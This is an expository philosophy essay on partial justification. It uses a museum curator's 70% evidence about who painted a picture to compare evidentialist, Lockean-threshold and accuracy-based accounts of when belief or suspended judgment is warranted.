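# Partial Justification, Belief and Suspended Judgment

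## The question and the terms it needs

In epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief, a person has partial justification for a proposition when she has some justification for it, whether or not she has enough to be justified in believing it. For example, a museum curator is studying a newly acquired picture. The brushwork and an entry in an old inventory suggest that a certain painter made it, but his pupils bought the same kind of canvas and copied him well. Her evidence makes it 70% likely that the picture is his. A laboratory is testing the pigments and will report next week. The question is what she may believe today.

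She could reply that the picture is his, since the evidence points that way. She could say it is too early to tell. Or she could say only that she is 70% confident. A person can surely be 70% confident of something and still think it too early to tell, even though these sound like rival replies. Philosophers disagree about such cases partly because they disagree about what belief requires, and partly because the phrase "partly justified" covers several different conditions. Definitions can clear up the confusion over the phrase, but they will not settle what belief requires.

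### Belief, suspension and credence

Outright belief, which is what "belief" without a qualifier means, is the yes-or-no state of taking a proposition to be true. Disbelief is belief in the negation, so the curator disbelieves the attribution if she believes that someone else made the picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* counts anyone who believes neither a proposition nor its negation as suspending judgment about it. Taken literally, this is too broad, as McGrath points out in *Being Neutral*, because a rock also believes neither. Suspension of judgment is better understood as the neutral response to a question one has considered. Philosophers dispute whether it is an attitude in its own right or only a lack of belief.

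A credence is a degree of confidence, which philosophers represent by a number from 0 to 1. In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but has a credence of about 0.9999 in the sum and about 0.9 in the weather. Saying only that Jackson believes both leaves out this difference. Conversely, someone who learns only that the curator's credence is 0.7 does not yet know whether she believes the attribution. A few philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey, have been drawn to the view that people have credences but no beliefs. If that were right, the curator's 70% would be a complete answer and there would be no puzzle. But nearly everything people ordinarily report about their own beliefs would then be mistaken.

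The 70% in the case is primarily a measure of the curator's evidence. Evidential support is the degree to which a person's total evidence favours a proposition over its negation, and her credence may or may not match it. If she badly wants the attribution to be correct, she may be 95% confident on evidence that supports it to 70%. The figure is also not an objective chance. The painter either made the picture or did not, so the objective chance that he made it is 1 or 0. Lennertz (2025) makes the same point in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* about a parcel that has either arrived or failed to arrive. How a body of evidence could fix an exact number is a hard question. Lennertz, following Timothy Williamson, takes the notion of evidential support for granted to see what it can explain, and the painting case relies on the same assumption.

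### Having justification and using it

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* broadly describes epistemic justification as the good standing of a belief by the standards that bear on knowledge. To call someone justified in believing a proposition, with no qualifier, is to judge that believing it is, overall, an epistemically proper response to her situation. A justified belief need not be true. If the laboratory finds a pigment that was first sold after the painter's death, the attribution was false, but the curator may still have been justified in believing it before the test.

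It also doesn't matter what the belief would do for her. An attribution to someone famous might make her career, but that isn't the relevant kind of reason. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) borrow John Heil's case of Sally, who has fairly good evidence that her husband is seeing another woman. If she believed it, her behaviour would lead to a divorce, and she would be better off staying married. Feldman and Conee conclude that she epistemically ought to believe it, although she prudentially ought not to.

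We also need to distinguish having justification from using it. If next week's results strongly favour the painter, the curator will have sufficient reason to believe the attribution, even if she is on holiday and has not thought about it. Epistemologists call this propositional justification. Doxastic justification applies to beliefs that someone holds, and it requires more. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, give the usual account: the person has sufficient epistemic reasons, she holds the belief, and the belief is appropriately connected to those reasons. Most epistemologists think this connection means that the belief is based on the reasons, but a belief based on excellent reasons can still be badly held. In an example of John Turri's, a juror believes a defendant guilty because of his motive, his threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints,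 but she relies on tea leaves to conclude that these facts make guilt likely.

Feldman and Conee use the term "well-founded" for roughly the same status, and they add a safeguard against selective use of evidence. A person may base her belief on part of her evidence, provided that the belief also fits every wider body of her evidence. A curator who relied on the inventory and ignored an equally weighty document in the same folder would fail that test.

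The distinction matters because a badly based belief might also be called "partly" justified. A curator might have conclusive laboratory results for an attribution but believe it because she likes the frame. Her evidence would then support the belief, but she would not hold it on the basis of that evidence. In the case considered here, her evidence gives the attribution only 70% support, however carefully she reasons, so the question is one of propositional justification. The same distinction applies to credences, so her evidence can justify a credence of 0.7 even if she arrives at that number by guessing.

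### Four things "partly justified" can mean

Someone who calls the curator partly justified might have any of these in mind:

- she has some reason to believe that the painter made the picture;
- she is justified to some degree in believing it;
- she is fully justified in having a middling credence in it;
- she is justified in believing that it is probable.

Having some reason is the least demanding. A reason counts in favour of a belief even if other reasons outweigh it. The inventory entry is a reason to believe the attribution, and it would remain one even if the other papers in the file made a pupil the likelier author. According to Schroeder (2010), in *what makes reasons sufficient?*, reasons for an option are sufficient when they weigh at least as much as the reasons for each alternative. Belief has two alternatives, disbelief and having no belief either way. If the evidence favours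 the attribution by 70 to 30, believing it is better supported than disbelieving it, but the reasons for believing must also weigh at least as much as the reasons for withholding belief. Schroeder thinks that the evidence for a proposition has to be substantially better than the evidence against it before belief is rational, and concedes that it is very hard to say how much better.

Justification to some degree is a status that the belief itself would have. If an archivist found a bill of sale naming the painter, it would be natural to call the curator's belief more justified than before. But there can be a reason for a belief that isn't justified to any degree. If the canvas and the inventory entry cancelled out exactly, leaving the attribution 50% likely on the evidence, the entry would still be a reason to believe the attribution, but it would be odd to call the belief even slightly justified.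 The difference between reasons and justification is more radical if epistemologists should give up the assumption that justification comes in degrees, as Logins argues in *The Paradox of Graded Justification*. The curator would then have reasons of various weights, but believing the attribution would simply be justified or not.

If confidence should match evidence, 0.7 is the credence the curator ought to have, so she is fully justified in it and only her confidence is partial. This is easy to get wrong because philosophers also call credences "partial beliefs", and a justified partial belief sounds like a partly justified belief. If 70% is too little for belief, she may be fully justified in the credence but not justified in believing the attribution. She may even be fully justified in a middling credence when she has nothing that favours the proposition. Suppose that on the day of delivery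 she knew only that there were two identical sealed crates, one holding a picture by the painter and the other a pupil's copy. She should then have had a credence of 0.5 that the left-hand crate held the painter's own work, although she had no more reason to think that it did than that it did not.

The belief that the attribution is probable is also an outright belief, but its object is a different proposition. Her evidence may put that proposition beyond serious doubt while leaving the attribution open. If the pigment turns out to be modern, the painter did not make the picture, but it will still be true that the attribution was probable on the evidence she had today. She could also be justified in believing that the attribution is probable without being justified in any particular credence. If a trusted colleague read the file and told her only "probably his", she would have good grounds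 for thinking the attribution probable, but no grounds for a credence of 0.7 over one of 0.6 or 0.8.

Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, hold that a credence just is a belief about evidential probability. A common objection relies on a case of Jason Konek's, which Lennertz discusses and which can be adapted to the museum example. A dealer whom the curator knows to be reliable writes that the painter made the picture if and only if a certain mathematical proposition is true. The curator cannot work out whether the proposition is true. A perfect reasoner with the same letter would know the mathematics and would therefore be certain whether the painter made the picture. The curator knows this, so she knows that her evidence makes the attribution either 100% or 0% likely, and she should not believe that the attribution is 70% likely on that evidence. Yet if she has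 some inkling about the mathematics, a credence of 0.7 may be reasonable.

Lennertz, who wants to keep credences and thoughts about probability together, replies that the woman in the example can *accept* a middling probability, letting it guide what she does in a given context without committing herself to its truth. The case seems to show that a reasonable middling credence need not come with a justified *belief* in a middling probability, unless one denies that her state is a credence. The dispute matters less for her original evidence because, whoever is right about credences, believing that the attribution is probable differs from believing the attribution.

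### Which attitude fits 70%?

Feldman and Conee's 1985 paper defends evidentialism, the view that epistemic justification depends entirely on evidence. Its central principle covers belief, disbelief and suspension alike. A person is justified at a given time in taking one of these attitudes toward a proposition if and only if taking that attitude toward it fits the evidence she has at the time. Someone who looks at a green lawn in broad daylight has evidence that fits believing that there is something green before her. Anyone who has tasted sugar has evidence that fits disbelieving that it is sour. Everyone's evidence about whether the number of ducks in existence is even is equally balanced, so suspension fits.

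The principle restricts the curator to the evidence she has, which excludes results still in the laboratory. Feldman and Conee apply it to Hilary Kornblith's example of a headstrong young physicist who is too wrapped up in his own success to hear a colleague's devastating objection. They maintain that if he was justified in believing his theory before the talk, and took in none of the objection, he is justified afterwards, and that his fault is one of character. Many people will still feel that the coming tests give the curator a reason to hold off. In *Suspension in Inquiry*, Staffel finds the same intuition about a detective who expects decisive DNA results tomorrow, and notes that it fits badly with theories that tie justification to present evidence.

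But the principle does not determine which attitude fits 70%. The evidence is overwhelming in the lawn and sugar cases and perfectly balanced in the ducks case, and the curator's evidence lies in between. If belief fits whenever the evidence favours a proposition over its negation, she is justified in believing the attribution. If belief fits only evidence about as good as a clear view of a lawn, she is justified in suspending judgment. Both views are consistent with the principle, because it does not define "fits". Feldman and Conee acknowledge in a note that there are difficult questions about fit. In another note, they allow that belief may vary in strength, in which case the more the evidence favours a proposition, the stronger the attitude that fits it.

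Their treatment of Sally shows how much this leaves open. They first conclude that her fairly good evidence justifies "at least some measure of belief" in the affair, and a few lines later that she has an epistemic obligation to believe it. Some measure of belief might be only a raised credence or a weak sort of belief, while an obligation to believe sounds like it concerns outright belief. The curator needs to know which verdict applies to her, but evidentialists disagree about how much support belief requires, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism*.

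The most permissive answer is that any net support licenses belief, so the curator may believe the attribution today. Feldman and Conee (2005) later held this view in *Some Virtues of Evidentialism*. According to the threshold, or Lockean, view, she may believe it only if her support, or the credence it warrants, reaches a set level below certainty, and 70% may well fall short. Other philosophers think that support must be of the right kind. One proposal is that belief requires normic support, which means that if the attribution were false, given her evidence, its falsity would require a special explanation. The remaining answer is that partial support licenses a credence or a weaker sort of belief, and that outright belief must wait until she has more evidence.

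## What it means to be partly justified

Most of these answers treat justification as a quantity and ask whether the curator has enough of it. Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, says explicitly that a person is more or less justified depending on the amount and strength of her evidence, and that calling her simply "justified" means she has the degree required by some standard of acceptability. On this view, "justified" works like "tall", since a person is tall if she has enough height. But other adjectives that come in degrees work differently. A partly open door is open, while a partly full glass is not full. Whether someone who is partly justified is justified therefore depends on which of these adjectives "justified" resembles.

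### Tall, flat and wet

Linguists call an adjective gradable when one thing can have more of the property than another. The linguists Chris Kennedy and Louise McNally sort gradable adjectives by the point on the scale at which the plain word begins to apply, and philosophers have applied their framework to "justified".

"Tall" is a relative adjective. Height alone doesn't determine who counts as tall, so the context has to supply a threshold, usually through a comparison group. A girl may be tall for a five-year-old but short compared with a basketball team. It also makes sense to say that Agatha is tall and Anastasia is taller.

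"Flat" and "wet" are absolute adjectives, which means that their meanings fix the threshold for applying them. "Flat" is maximal, because strictly only things at the top of the scale are flat. If someone persuades you that your desk is flatter than the pavement, you have to admit that the pavement is not quite flat. "Wet" is minimal, because any moisture at all makes a shirt wet. Some absolute adjectives have a scale with both a top and a bottom and can be used as either maximal or minimal. Kennedy's example is "transparent", applied to a car window that darkens gradually from clear to black. When the window is nearly black, one can say that it isn't quite opaque and is still transparent, so any positive degree of transparency is enough. When it is nearly clear, one can say that it isn't quite transparent, so only complete transparency is enough.

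Suppose the curator is partly justified in the sense that her belief would fall between the bottom and the top of the scale of justification. If "justified" is relative, she might count as justified when chatting to a colleague but not when writing the museum's catalogue. If it is maximal, she is not, strictly speaking, justified as long as any justification is missing. If it is minimal, she is already justified, in the way that a damp shirt is wet.

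### Evidence from usage

"Justified" passes the usual tests for gradability. People call one decision as justified as another, ask how justified some football fans' fears were, and describe concerns as completely justified. In earlier work with John Hawthorne, Logins argued that it is an absolute adjective and behaves mostly like a maximal one. We can say "completely justified" but not "completely tall". A belief that is not justified is unjustified, whereas a person who is not tall need not be short. Saying that Peter is justified in expecting higher petrol prices but could be more justified sounds slightly off, as does saying that a line is straight but could be straighter. Ordinary informants also tend to find "this is justified and that is more justified" marginal. Some epistemologists find it perfectly acceptable, but their theories may be influencing their judgment.

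The Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of texts and transcripts, provides similar evidence. It contains "fully justified" 114 times, "completely justified" 95 times and "perfectly justified" 71 times, but "very justified" only 14 times. "Very justified" should be common if "justified" worked like "tall". In an informal Twitter poll, 46 of 68 respondents thought "very justified" was marginal or a creative use of language.

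Siscoe (2021), in *Belief, Rational and Justified*, treats "justified" as an adjective like "tall", which applies in different degrees. In one example, Frank sees the final score at a basketball game, and Joe hears from a co-worker the next day that the same team won. Siscoe thinks that both are justified in believing that the team won, but that Frank is more justified. Joe can even be "completely justified", because "completely" sometimes just means "very", as when someone is completely jealous of a friend's holiday but his wife is more jealous still. There also seems to be no sharp line where justification starts. A scientist who keeps observing black ravens will eventually be justified in believing that all ravens are black, but no single raven seems to make the difference, just as no single inch seems to make a person tall.

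Siscoe backs this up with an experiment on 21 native English speakers. When two people differed noticeably in height, most participants picked out "the tall one", but when two lines were both bent, most said that neither was "the straight one". To test "justified", Siscoe described two gardeners, Bill, who knows that his sapling has a 40% chance of reaching 100 feet, and Jay, who knows that his has a 20% chance. Asked which of them was justified in believing that his tree would reach 100 feet, most participants chose Bill. But when the example was two people who look at a cloudless sky and form absurd beliefs about rain, most said that neither had rational beliefs. Siscoe concludes that "rational" is absolute and "justified" is relative.

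The result for Bill is hard to believe. His evidence makes it more likely than not that the tree will fall short, so he seems to have better grounds for disbelief. The phrase "the one who is justified" also suggests that one of the two men is justified, which may have led participants to compare them. A later repeat of the test with a larger sample did not reproduce the result.

Siscoe's other arguments do not clearly favour a relative reading either. The raven example shows that people tolerate small differences, but they do so with absolute words too. Strictly, any poison makes a drink poisonous, yet someone who only cares about falling ill will not think that one milligram more or less matters. Siscoe also observes that a jeweller can reject 22-carat gold by saying that the ring needs to be pure, while a boss who wants an eyewitness cannot reject Joe by saying that she needs someone who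 is justified. That is a good reason to doubt that "justified" is maximal, but it could still be a minimal word like "bent", since asking for a bent nail does not rule out a slightly bent one.

This suggests another classification, on which "justified" has a scale with both a top and a bottom, and its default reading is minimal. "Open" is like this, since a door that is ajar is open, though "completely open" refers to the top of the scale. The corpus has "somewhat justified" 36 times and "partly" or "partially justified" 27 times, whereas "partly tall" sounds wrong. "Slightly justified" is a problem for this classification, because "slightly" normally goes well with minimal adjectives and the corpus has the phrase only once. But "slightly" is also awkward with many other adjectives formed from verbs, such as "documented" and "needed", so the awkwardness may have nothing to do with justification.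 Comparatives also support the classification. A shirt that is wetter than another must be wet, and calling one belief more justified than another usually suggests that it is justified. That suggestion seems weaker in just the cases at issue here. One can say that the curator is more justified in believing the attribution than in denying it, and add without obvious contradiction that she is not yet justified in doing either.

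The evidence against a relative reading seems fairly good, but the choice between maximal and minimal looks much closer, and "justified" may shift between the two as "transparent" does. None of this should carry too much weight in epistemology, because most everyday uses of "justified" concern actions, and a "partly justified" complaint may be entirely justified in some parts and baseless in others. Mortini (2025), in *Epistemic Justification and the Folk Conceptual Gap*, discusses a similar difficulty for surveys that ask lay people whether someone's belief is justified, and is cautiously optimistic that better surveys could overcome it.

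### Where the scale begins

Even if "justified" has a minimal reading, it doesn't follow that the curator may believe the attribution, or that anyone with a shred of evidence for something may believe it. Any positive profit makes a business profitable, but a café that takes £500 a day and spends £600 has revenue and no profit. Likewise, a person may need much more than a shred of evidence to have any justification at all.

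The example of a fair coin makes this plausible. Someone who knows only that a coin is fair is not justified at all in believing that it will land heads, although the probability of heads is 0.5. If being not justified at all is the bottom of the scale, then the bottom corresponds to a probability of at least one half. On the minimal reading, the curator is justified if her evidence puts her above the bottom, but this doesn't settle whether 70% is enough.

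"At all" does not always mark the bottom of a scale. A person may say that she is not confident at all that a die will land on three, but also that she is three times more confident that a coin will land heads. She must then have some confidence about the die. Similarly, a road that is not flat at all need not be as bumpy as a road can be. "Not justified at all" might therefore mean "nowhere near fully justified", with the coin belief low on the scale but not at zero. The conclusion holds on either reading, because a person who is not justified at all is not justified.

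The minimal reading makes it awkward to say, as people often do, that the curator has some justification for the attribution but not enough. If having some justification means being above the bottom of the scale, and being above the bottom is enough to be justified, then this description contradicts itself. It makes sense if "some justification" means some reason to believe, in the way that the café has some revenue.

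### Is degree of justification probability?

A simple proposal is that the scale is probability. If *E* is a person's total evidence, the degree to which she is justified in believing *p* is Pr(*p* | *E*), the probability of *p* given *E*. Martin Smith rejects the proposal but describes its appeal in a passage that Logins quotes. The proposal makes comparisons straightforward, because a person has more justification for one proposition than for another exactly when her evidence makes the first more probable. On this proposal, the curator's degree of justification is 0.7 for the attribution and 0.3 for its negation. Someone who thinks "justified" works like "tall" can add that she is justified when the number passes some threshold, and someone who thinks it works like "flat" can add that the number has to be 1.

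Even its friends should restrict the proposal to propositional justification, because a highly probable belief may still be badly based. The fair coin is a problem too, since the proposal gives the belief in heads a degree of 0.5, half of what anyone could have, when the belief seems not to be justified at all. One repair is to start the scale at one half, for instance by setting

*J*(*p*) = 2 × Pr(*p* | *E*) − 1

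whenever the probability is above 0.5, and *J*(*p*) = 0 otherwise. The coin belief then gets 0 and the curator's attribution gets 0.4. But squaring the result would give her 0.16 while keeping the same zero, the same maximum and the same order among beliefs. Nothing in the way people compare beliefs seems to favour one of these numbers over the other.

Ordinary usage strengthens the suspicion that the numbers are spurious. One Google search found 1,390 hits for "fifty per cent confident" and 6 for "fifty percent justified", and 61,300 for "twice as confident" and 6 for "twice as justified". Such counts are crude, but "half justified" appears only once in the corpus, and the only percentage used with "justified" there is 100. The phrases are also odd in themselves. If the evidence made one attribution 80% likely and another 40% likely, the proposal implies that the curator would be twice as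 justified in believing the first. But she does not seem to have half as much of anything that would license believing the second.

A defender could fairly reply that a quantity may exist even if ordinary speakers never measure it. But the ordinary notion of justification seems to provide only an order, which linguists call an ordinal scale, like the finishing places in a race without the times. Theories that rank propositions by how abnormal it would be for them to be false need only an ordinal scale, which is one point in their favour.

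Suspension raises a different objection. Suppose a letter turns up that favours a pupil and lowers the probability of the attribution from 70% to 50%. The curator presumably has more justification for suspending judgment than before, even though the attribution has become less probable. The probability of the negation has risen, but it doesn't measure her justification for suspending either, because a second letter that raised it to 95% would give her less reason to suspend. One could say that justification for suspending depends on how close the probability is to one half. But then degree of justification would be probability for belief and something else for suspension, and the proposal would lose much of its simplicity.

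### The paradox of graded justification

Logins suspects that there is no right scale to find, because the following three claims are each plausible and cannot all be true:

1. Epistemic justification is an absolute property, like being empty or being straight.
2. Epistemic justification comes in degrees.
3. Absolute properties do not come in degrees.

The case for treating justification as all-or-nothing is that it resembles permission. Alston reports that most epistemologists who had tried to explain justification did so in terms of obligations, so that a belief is justified if holding it violates none. A driver can tell whether she may park somewhere by reading the signs, without comparing her car with others, and no legally parked car is more permitted than another. The case for degrees of justification rests on ordinary comparisons. It seems natural to say that the belief that the Earth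 is round is more justified than the belief that an impact killed the dinosaurs.

For the third claim, Logins relies on the linguist Heather Burnett, who explains comparatives through comparison classes. John is taller than Mary if there is some group relative to which John counts as tall and Mary does not. But whether a glass is empty depends only on what is in it, so there is no group relative to which a quarter-full glass counts as empty and a half-full glass does not. On Burnett's account, neither glass is literally emptier than the other, and people who call one emptier are using the word loosely.

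Rejecting the first claim would mean treating "justified" like "tall" again. Logins objects that normative notions do not work like that, because complying with a norm is all or nothing. So is having sufficient reasons, since sufficient reasons cannot become more sufficient. Some philosophers do make justification depend on context. Siscoe cites views on which a justified belief needs more evidence when more is at stake. Bradley (2025), in *Ought, context, and why epistemologists are talking past each other*, explores whether context could dissolve the dispute between internalists and externalists. Internalists think justification depends only on the believer's own perspective, while externalists think it also depends on such things as the reliability of her methods. But justification can vary with context without coming in degrees, just as parking rules differ between cities even though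 a car in any one city is either legally parked or not.

A referee raised a better objection to Logins. Being tall enough to reach a shelf is all or nothing, but height still comes in degrees. Perhaps being justified likewise means being justified enough, where the underlying justification comes in degrees. Logins replies that "justification" is just the noun for being justified, as "redness" is for being red, and that linguists treat "justified" and "justified enough" as different constructions. This does not seem to answer the objection. Having sufficient reasons may be all or nothing, but the reasons still have weights, so an all-or-nothing verdict can depend on something graded. The remaining dispute is whether that graded thing should be called "justification".

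One could instead reject the third claim, since "wet" looks like a counterexample. One can tell whether a shirt is wet just by feeling it, yet a shirt that fell in the bath is wetter than one that caught a few drops. It is literally wetter, since one could count the drops. Logins admits that the problem is serious and that his two replies to it are in tension. One is to restate the paradox for maximal uses only. "Justified" surely has some uses on which it resembles "empty", and if emptiness has no degrees, neither does the property "justified" picks out on those uses. But this is a problem only for someone who thinks that full justification comes in degrees. The amount of water in a glass is a matter of degree even though the glass is either full or not. Logins would prefer not to recognise two properties, full justification and some justification, where one might do. But recognising two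 seems a small drawback, given how readily people speak of both.

The other reply is that degrees of wetness are loose talk. After a shower, people accept a towel with a few drops on it as not wet, but they never call a completely dry towel wet. Burnett explains this asymmetry by saying that people treat slightly wet things as similar to dry ones but not the reverse. This may explain why people use "not wet" so loosely, but a shirt with five extra drops still seems literally wetter.

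Logins himself rejects the second claim. He holds that, strictly speaking, no belief is ever more justified than another. People who say otherwise are speaking loosely, as they do when they call France more hexagonal than Belgium. Neither country has a degree of hexagonality, but France is closer to being a hexagon. Likewise, one belief can be closer to being justified than another. If 70% is too little, the curator's belief would be close to justified, but not literally partly justified, and a bill of sale naming the painter might make it justified.

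Logins finds support for this in the variety of scales that philosophers have proposed. If comparisons of justification are improvised, one would expect theorists who think about probability to build a scale out of probability, and theorists who think about reliable methods to build one out of reliability. *On degrees of justification* (Betz 2011) proposes another scale, meant for controversial debates, on which a thesis's degree of justification is the proportion of coherent positions on which it is true. In a debate with two theses, *a* and *b*, and one argument, from *a* to *b*, one can coherently accept both, reject both, or reject *a* and accept *b*, but not accept *a* and reject *b*. Since *b* is true on two of the three coherent positions, its degree of justification is 2/3, while that of *a* is 1/3. These scales differ, but philosophers also disagree about what makes a belief justified,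 so they would probably disagree about the scale even if there were a real one.

A more serious difficulty arises when both beliefs are justified. The beliefs about the Earth and the dinosaurs presumably both are, so the first cannot be closer to being justified than the second. Closeness to justification works well for the curator, whose belief may not be fully justified, but not for Frank and Joe. Logins could say that speakers who compare two justified beliefs are really comparing something else, such as how probable they are. Or he could cite the informants who found such comparisons marginal. But his own main example is such a comparison, and it does not sound marginal.

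### Theories that need degrees

Some philosophers use degrees of justification as evidence for a theory of justification. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) argues that the ordinary standards for justified belief depend on how reliably the process behind a belief produces true beliefs. Logins points out that Goldman defends this partly by comparing beliefs. People regard some beliefs as more justified than others, and these judgments go along with their views about which processes are more reliable, so the degree of justification seems to be a function of the degree of reliability. For example, a curator who decided who made a painting by examining the brushwork in good light would be more justified than one who glanced at it across a crowded room, and her method is also more likely to identify the painter correctly.

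Logins thinks that arguments of this form fail if justification has no degrees, because the theory then has nothing to explain. This is too strong. Even if people speak loosely when they compare the two curators, they still agree about which one to rank higher, and reliability might be the best explanation of that agreement. Goldman would have to give up the claim that reliability measures an amount of justification, but he could still hold that a belief is justified when the process that produced it is reliable enough.

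Pallagrosi (2024) argues in *Knowledge Comes in Degrees* that knowledge can be better or worse, although most philosophers think that a person either knows something or does not. The argument has two premises: justification is a constituent of knowledge, as the traditional analysis holds, and justification is intrinsically gradable. If beliefs can only be closer to being justified or further from it, the second premise is false.

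Bayesians, who model reasonable confidence with probability theory, can more easily avoid talk of partial justification. One of them writes that a black raven justifies the hypothesis that all unobserved ravens are black more than a white sneaker does. This claim compares how strongly two pieces of evidence support a hypothesis, so "supports" can replace "justifies" without changing the point. Likewise, the curator's evidence can support the attribution to degree 70% even if she is not justified to any degree in believing it. A philosopher who thinks justification is just permission still has to say how much support a permitted belief needs.

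## How much support belief needs

Feldman and Conee accept the least demanding plausible answer, that belief needs only more support than disbelief. They hold that "any modest overall support" is enough to justify belief, and that suspension is the justified attitude when the evidence is evenly balanced. On their view, the curator's 70% is more than she needs, since 51% would be enough. For knowledge, they require evidence that supports the belief beyond all reasonable doubt, which is the standard in criminal courts. Their standard for belief is closer to that of civil courts, where a claimant wins if her case is more likely true than not. So the curator may believe today that the painter made the picture, but she would not know it even if she were right.

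Feldman and Conee defended the view again in a 2018 essay, *Between Belief and Disbelief*. "Barely indicating truth is still indicating truth," they write, and they argue that believing fits such an indication. Withholding judgment does not fit, because it favours neither side when the evidence points, however weakly, towards the painter.

They add two clarifications that make this easier to accept. First, developing a point from their 1985 paper, they say that one should believe with less conviction when one has less support. Second, believing something does not mean that one should act on it. If the curator's conviction is low and she can get more evidence before she has to act, it may be wiser to wait for the laboratory than to send the attribution to the printer.

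The argument still seems too quick. A civil court must find for one party or the other, so it makes sense for the smallest advantage to decide the case, but nobody has to reach a verdict about the painter today. Feldman and Conee assume that withholding judgment fits only evidence that favors neither side, but it might also fit evidence that is too weak to settle the question.

### When the evidence is known to be scanty

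Suppose the museum has forty boxes of the painter's papers and the curator has opened one, which contains a slip that makes the attribution 52% likely. She knows that the other thirty-nine boxes probably bear on the question, but has no idea which way. It seems reasonable for her to have no opinion yet. On Feldman and Conee's view, this would be a mistake, since her evidence justifies belief rather than suspension.

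The unopened boxes don't cancel the effect of the slip, even if her knowledge of them is part of her total evidence. If she expected the boxes to count against the painter on average, she would already have reason to be less than 52% confident. Feldman and Conee's standard depends only on which way her evidence points, not on how much of it she has.

They clarify, more helpfully, that the belief they recommend would be very faint and that she need not act on it. But then it is hard to see how she differs from someone who is also 52% confident but suspends judgment, since both would go on opening boxes. If the difference is only whether to call the state "belief", the view is less bold than it sounds, and a lot depends on how weak a state belief can be. If believing involves more, such as treating the question as closed, then 52% confidence after opening one box in forty looks like far too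 little.

Some philosophers object more generally, even when the evidence is strong. In *Against Evidential Minimalism*, Buckley argues against the view that strong evidence for a proposition, meaning evidence good enough for knowledge, is by itself a reason to believe it, or becomes one once the person meets some easy conditions, such as having the evidence and considering the question. Daniel Whiting's example shows why the conditions are needed. Evidence that the cakes are burning is also evidence that no monkey is dancing in the space they occupy, but a cook who never thinks about monkeys has not neglected a reason. Minimalists, as Buckley calls people who hold this view, can say that the reason appears once somebody raises the question.

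Buckley replies that a person can have strong evidence, appreciate what it supports, consider the question and still not form the belief, without being open to any criticism. If so, she plausibly had no epistemic reason to form it. The minimalist can deny this last step, but Buckley argues that minimalism faces a problem either way. Buckley uses measles to explain what it is to possess evidence, and the example can also illustrate this dispute. A doctor who sees Koplik spots on a patient, knows they are a sign of measles and comes to no view about whether he has it is surely open to criticism. A stranger on a bus who knows just as much, wonders for a moment and goes back to her newspaper doesn't seem to be. The difference is that the doctor's job requires her to find out. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen generalises the point by claiming that evidence gives someone a reason to believe only if she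 has some further reason, perhaps moral or practical, to form true beliefs about the matter.

Buckley's argument is effective against the claim that evidence alone demands belief, but it does less damage to Feldman and Conee's later view. In 1985 they wrote that Sally ought to believe in her husband's affair, but in 2018 they denied that a person has any duty to take a justified attitude. On the later view, the stranger on the bus is not a counterexample, because she would be justified in believing that the passenger has measles even though she doesn't form the belief. She also doesn't clearly suspend judgment, since someone who drops a question has not taken a neutral stand on it. The forty boxes are a harder case for Feldman and Conee, because the curator does take a neutral stand, and they have to say that she is wrong to do so.

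### A level above one half

Most philosophers who think that 52% is too little, and who still want to measure support by probability, adopt the threshold view. Choose a level *t* that is above one half and below certainty. A person should then

- believe a proposition if her credence in it is *t* or above;
- disbelieve it if her credence is 1 − *t* or below;
- suspend judgment if her credence lies in between.

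If *t* is 0.9, the curator should believe the attribution at 90% confidence or more and disbelieve it at 10% or less, so at 70% she should suspend judgment. If *t* is 0.6, she should believe it. The view is also called the Lockean thesis, after passages in Locke's *Essay* that seem to treat belief as nothing more than high enough confidence. Richard Foley gave the thesis its modern form in 1992.

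For the view to be about justification, "credence" must mean the credence that a person's evidence warrants. Otherwise, wishful thinking could justify a belief. Some defenders go further and say that belief just is high credence, while others think the two are distinct states that ought to agree. Both versions raise the question of how much support a belief needs.

The view explains why nobody should believe that a fair coin will land heads, why people can reasonably believe things they are not certain of, and how small pieces of evidence, none of them decisive, can add up to a justified belief. Its best-known problem is that a person can be entitled to believe each of two propositions without being entitled to believe both together, as *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) points out. If the threshold is 0.9 and two unrelated attributions are each 90%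 likely, the chance that both are correct is only 81%. The lottery and preface paradoxes arise from this.

### Deriving the threshold from accuracy

So far the threshold is only a number someone has picked. A more recent argument tries to explain why there should be one at all. It starts from William James's observation that people who want knowledge have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. These aims conflict because someone who believes more propositions will miss fewer truths but risk more errors. *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) turns the two aims into scores for belief, disbelief and suspension, which depend only on the attitude and on whether the proposition is true.

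Let a true belief be worth *R* and let a false belief cost *W*, where both are positive. Suspending judgment scores 0. Disbelief, as belief in the negation, earns *R* if the proposition is false and costs *W* if it is true. If the probability of the proposition is *x*, the expected score for believing it is

*xR* − (1 − *x*)*W*.

Believing is better than suspending when this is greater than 0. Rearranging gives *x*(*R* + *W*) > *W*, and therefore

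*x* > *W* / (*R* + *W*).

Believing is better than suspending when *x* is above the threshold, *W* / (*R* + *W*). The same calculation shows that disbelieving is better than suspending when *x* is below *R* / (*R* + *W*), which is 1 minus the threshold. Easwaran (2016), in *Dr. Truthlove*, and Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, both prove versions of this result. Dorst describes a belief as an epistemic bet, which the believer wins if the proposition is true and loses if it is false. She should take the bet when the chance of winning is high enough given what she stands to lose.

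If the curator cares equally about gaining truths and avoiding errors, *W* = *R* and the threshold is 50%. Believing the attribution has an expected score of 0.7*R* − 0.3*R*, or 0.4*R*, so she should believe it. If she thinks an error is nine times as bad as a truth is good, *W* = 9*R* and the threshold rises to 90%. Believing then has an expected score of 0.7*R* − 2.7*R*, or −2*R*, and disbelieving does even worse at −6*R*, so she should suspend judgment. If she believed the attribution in a hundred files like this one, she would gain about seventy truths and thirty errors. Whether that is better than suspending judgment depends on how bad she thinks the errors are.

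| Cost of an error | Threshold for belief | Range for suspension | Expected score for believing at 70% | Best attitude at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = *R* | 50% | 50% only | 0.4*R* | Belief |
| *W* = 2*R* | about 67% | about 33% to 67% | 0.1*R* | Belief |
| *W* = 3*R* | 75% | 25% to 75% | −0.2*R* | Suspension |
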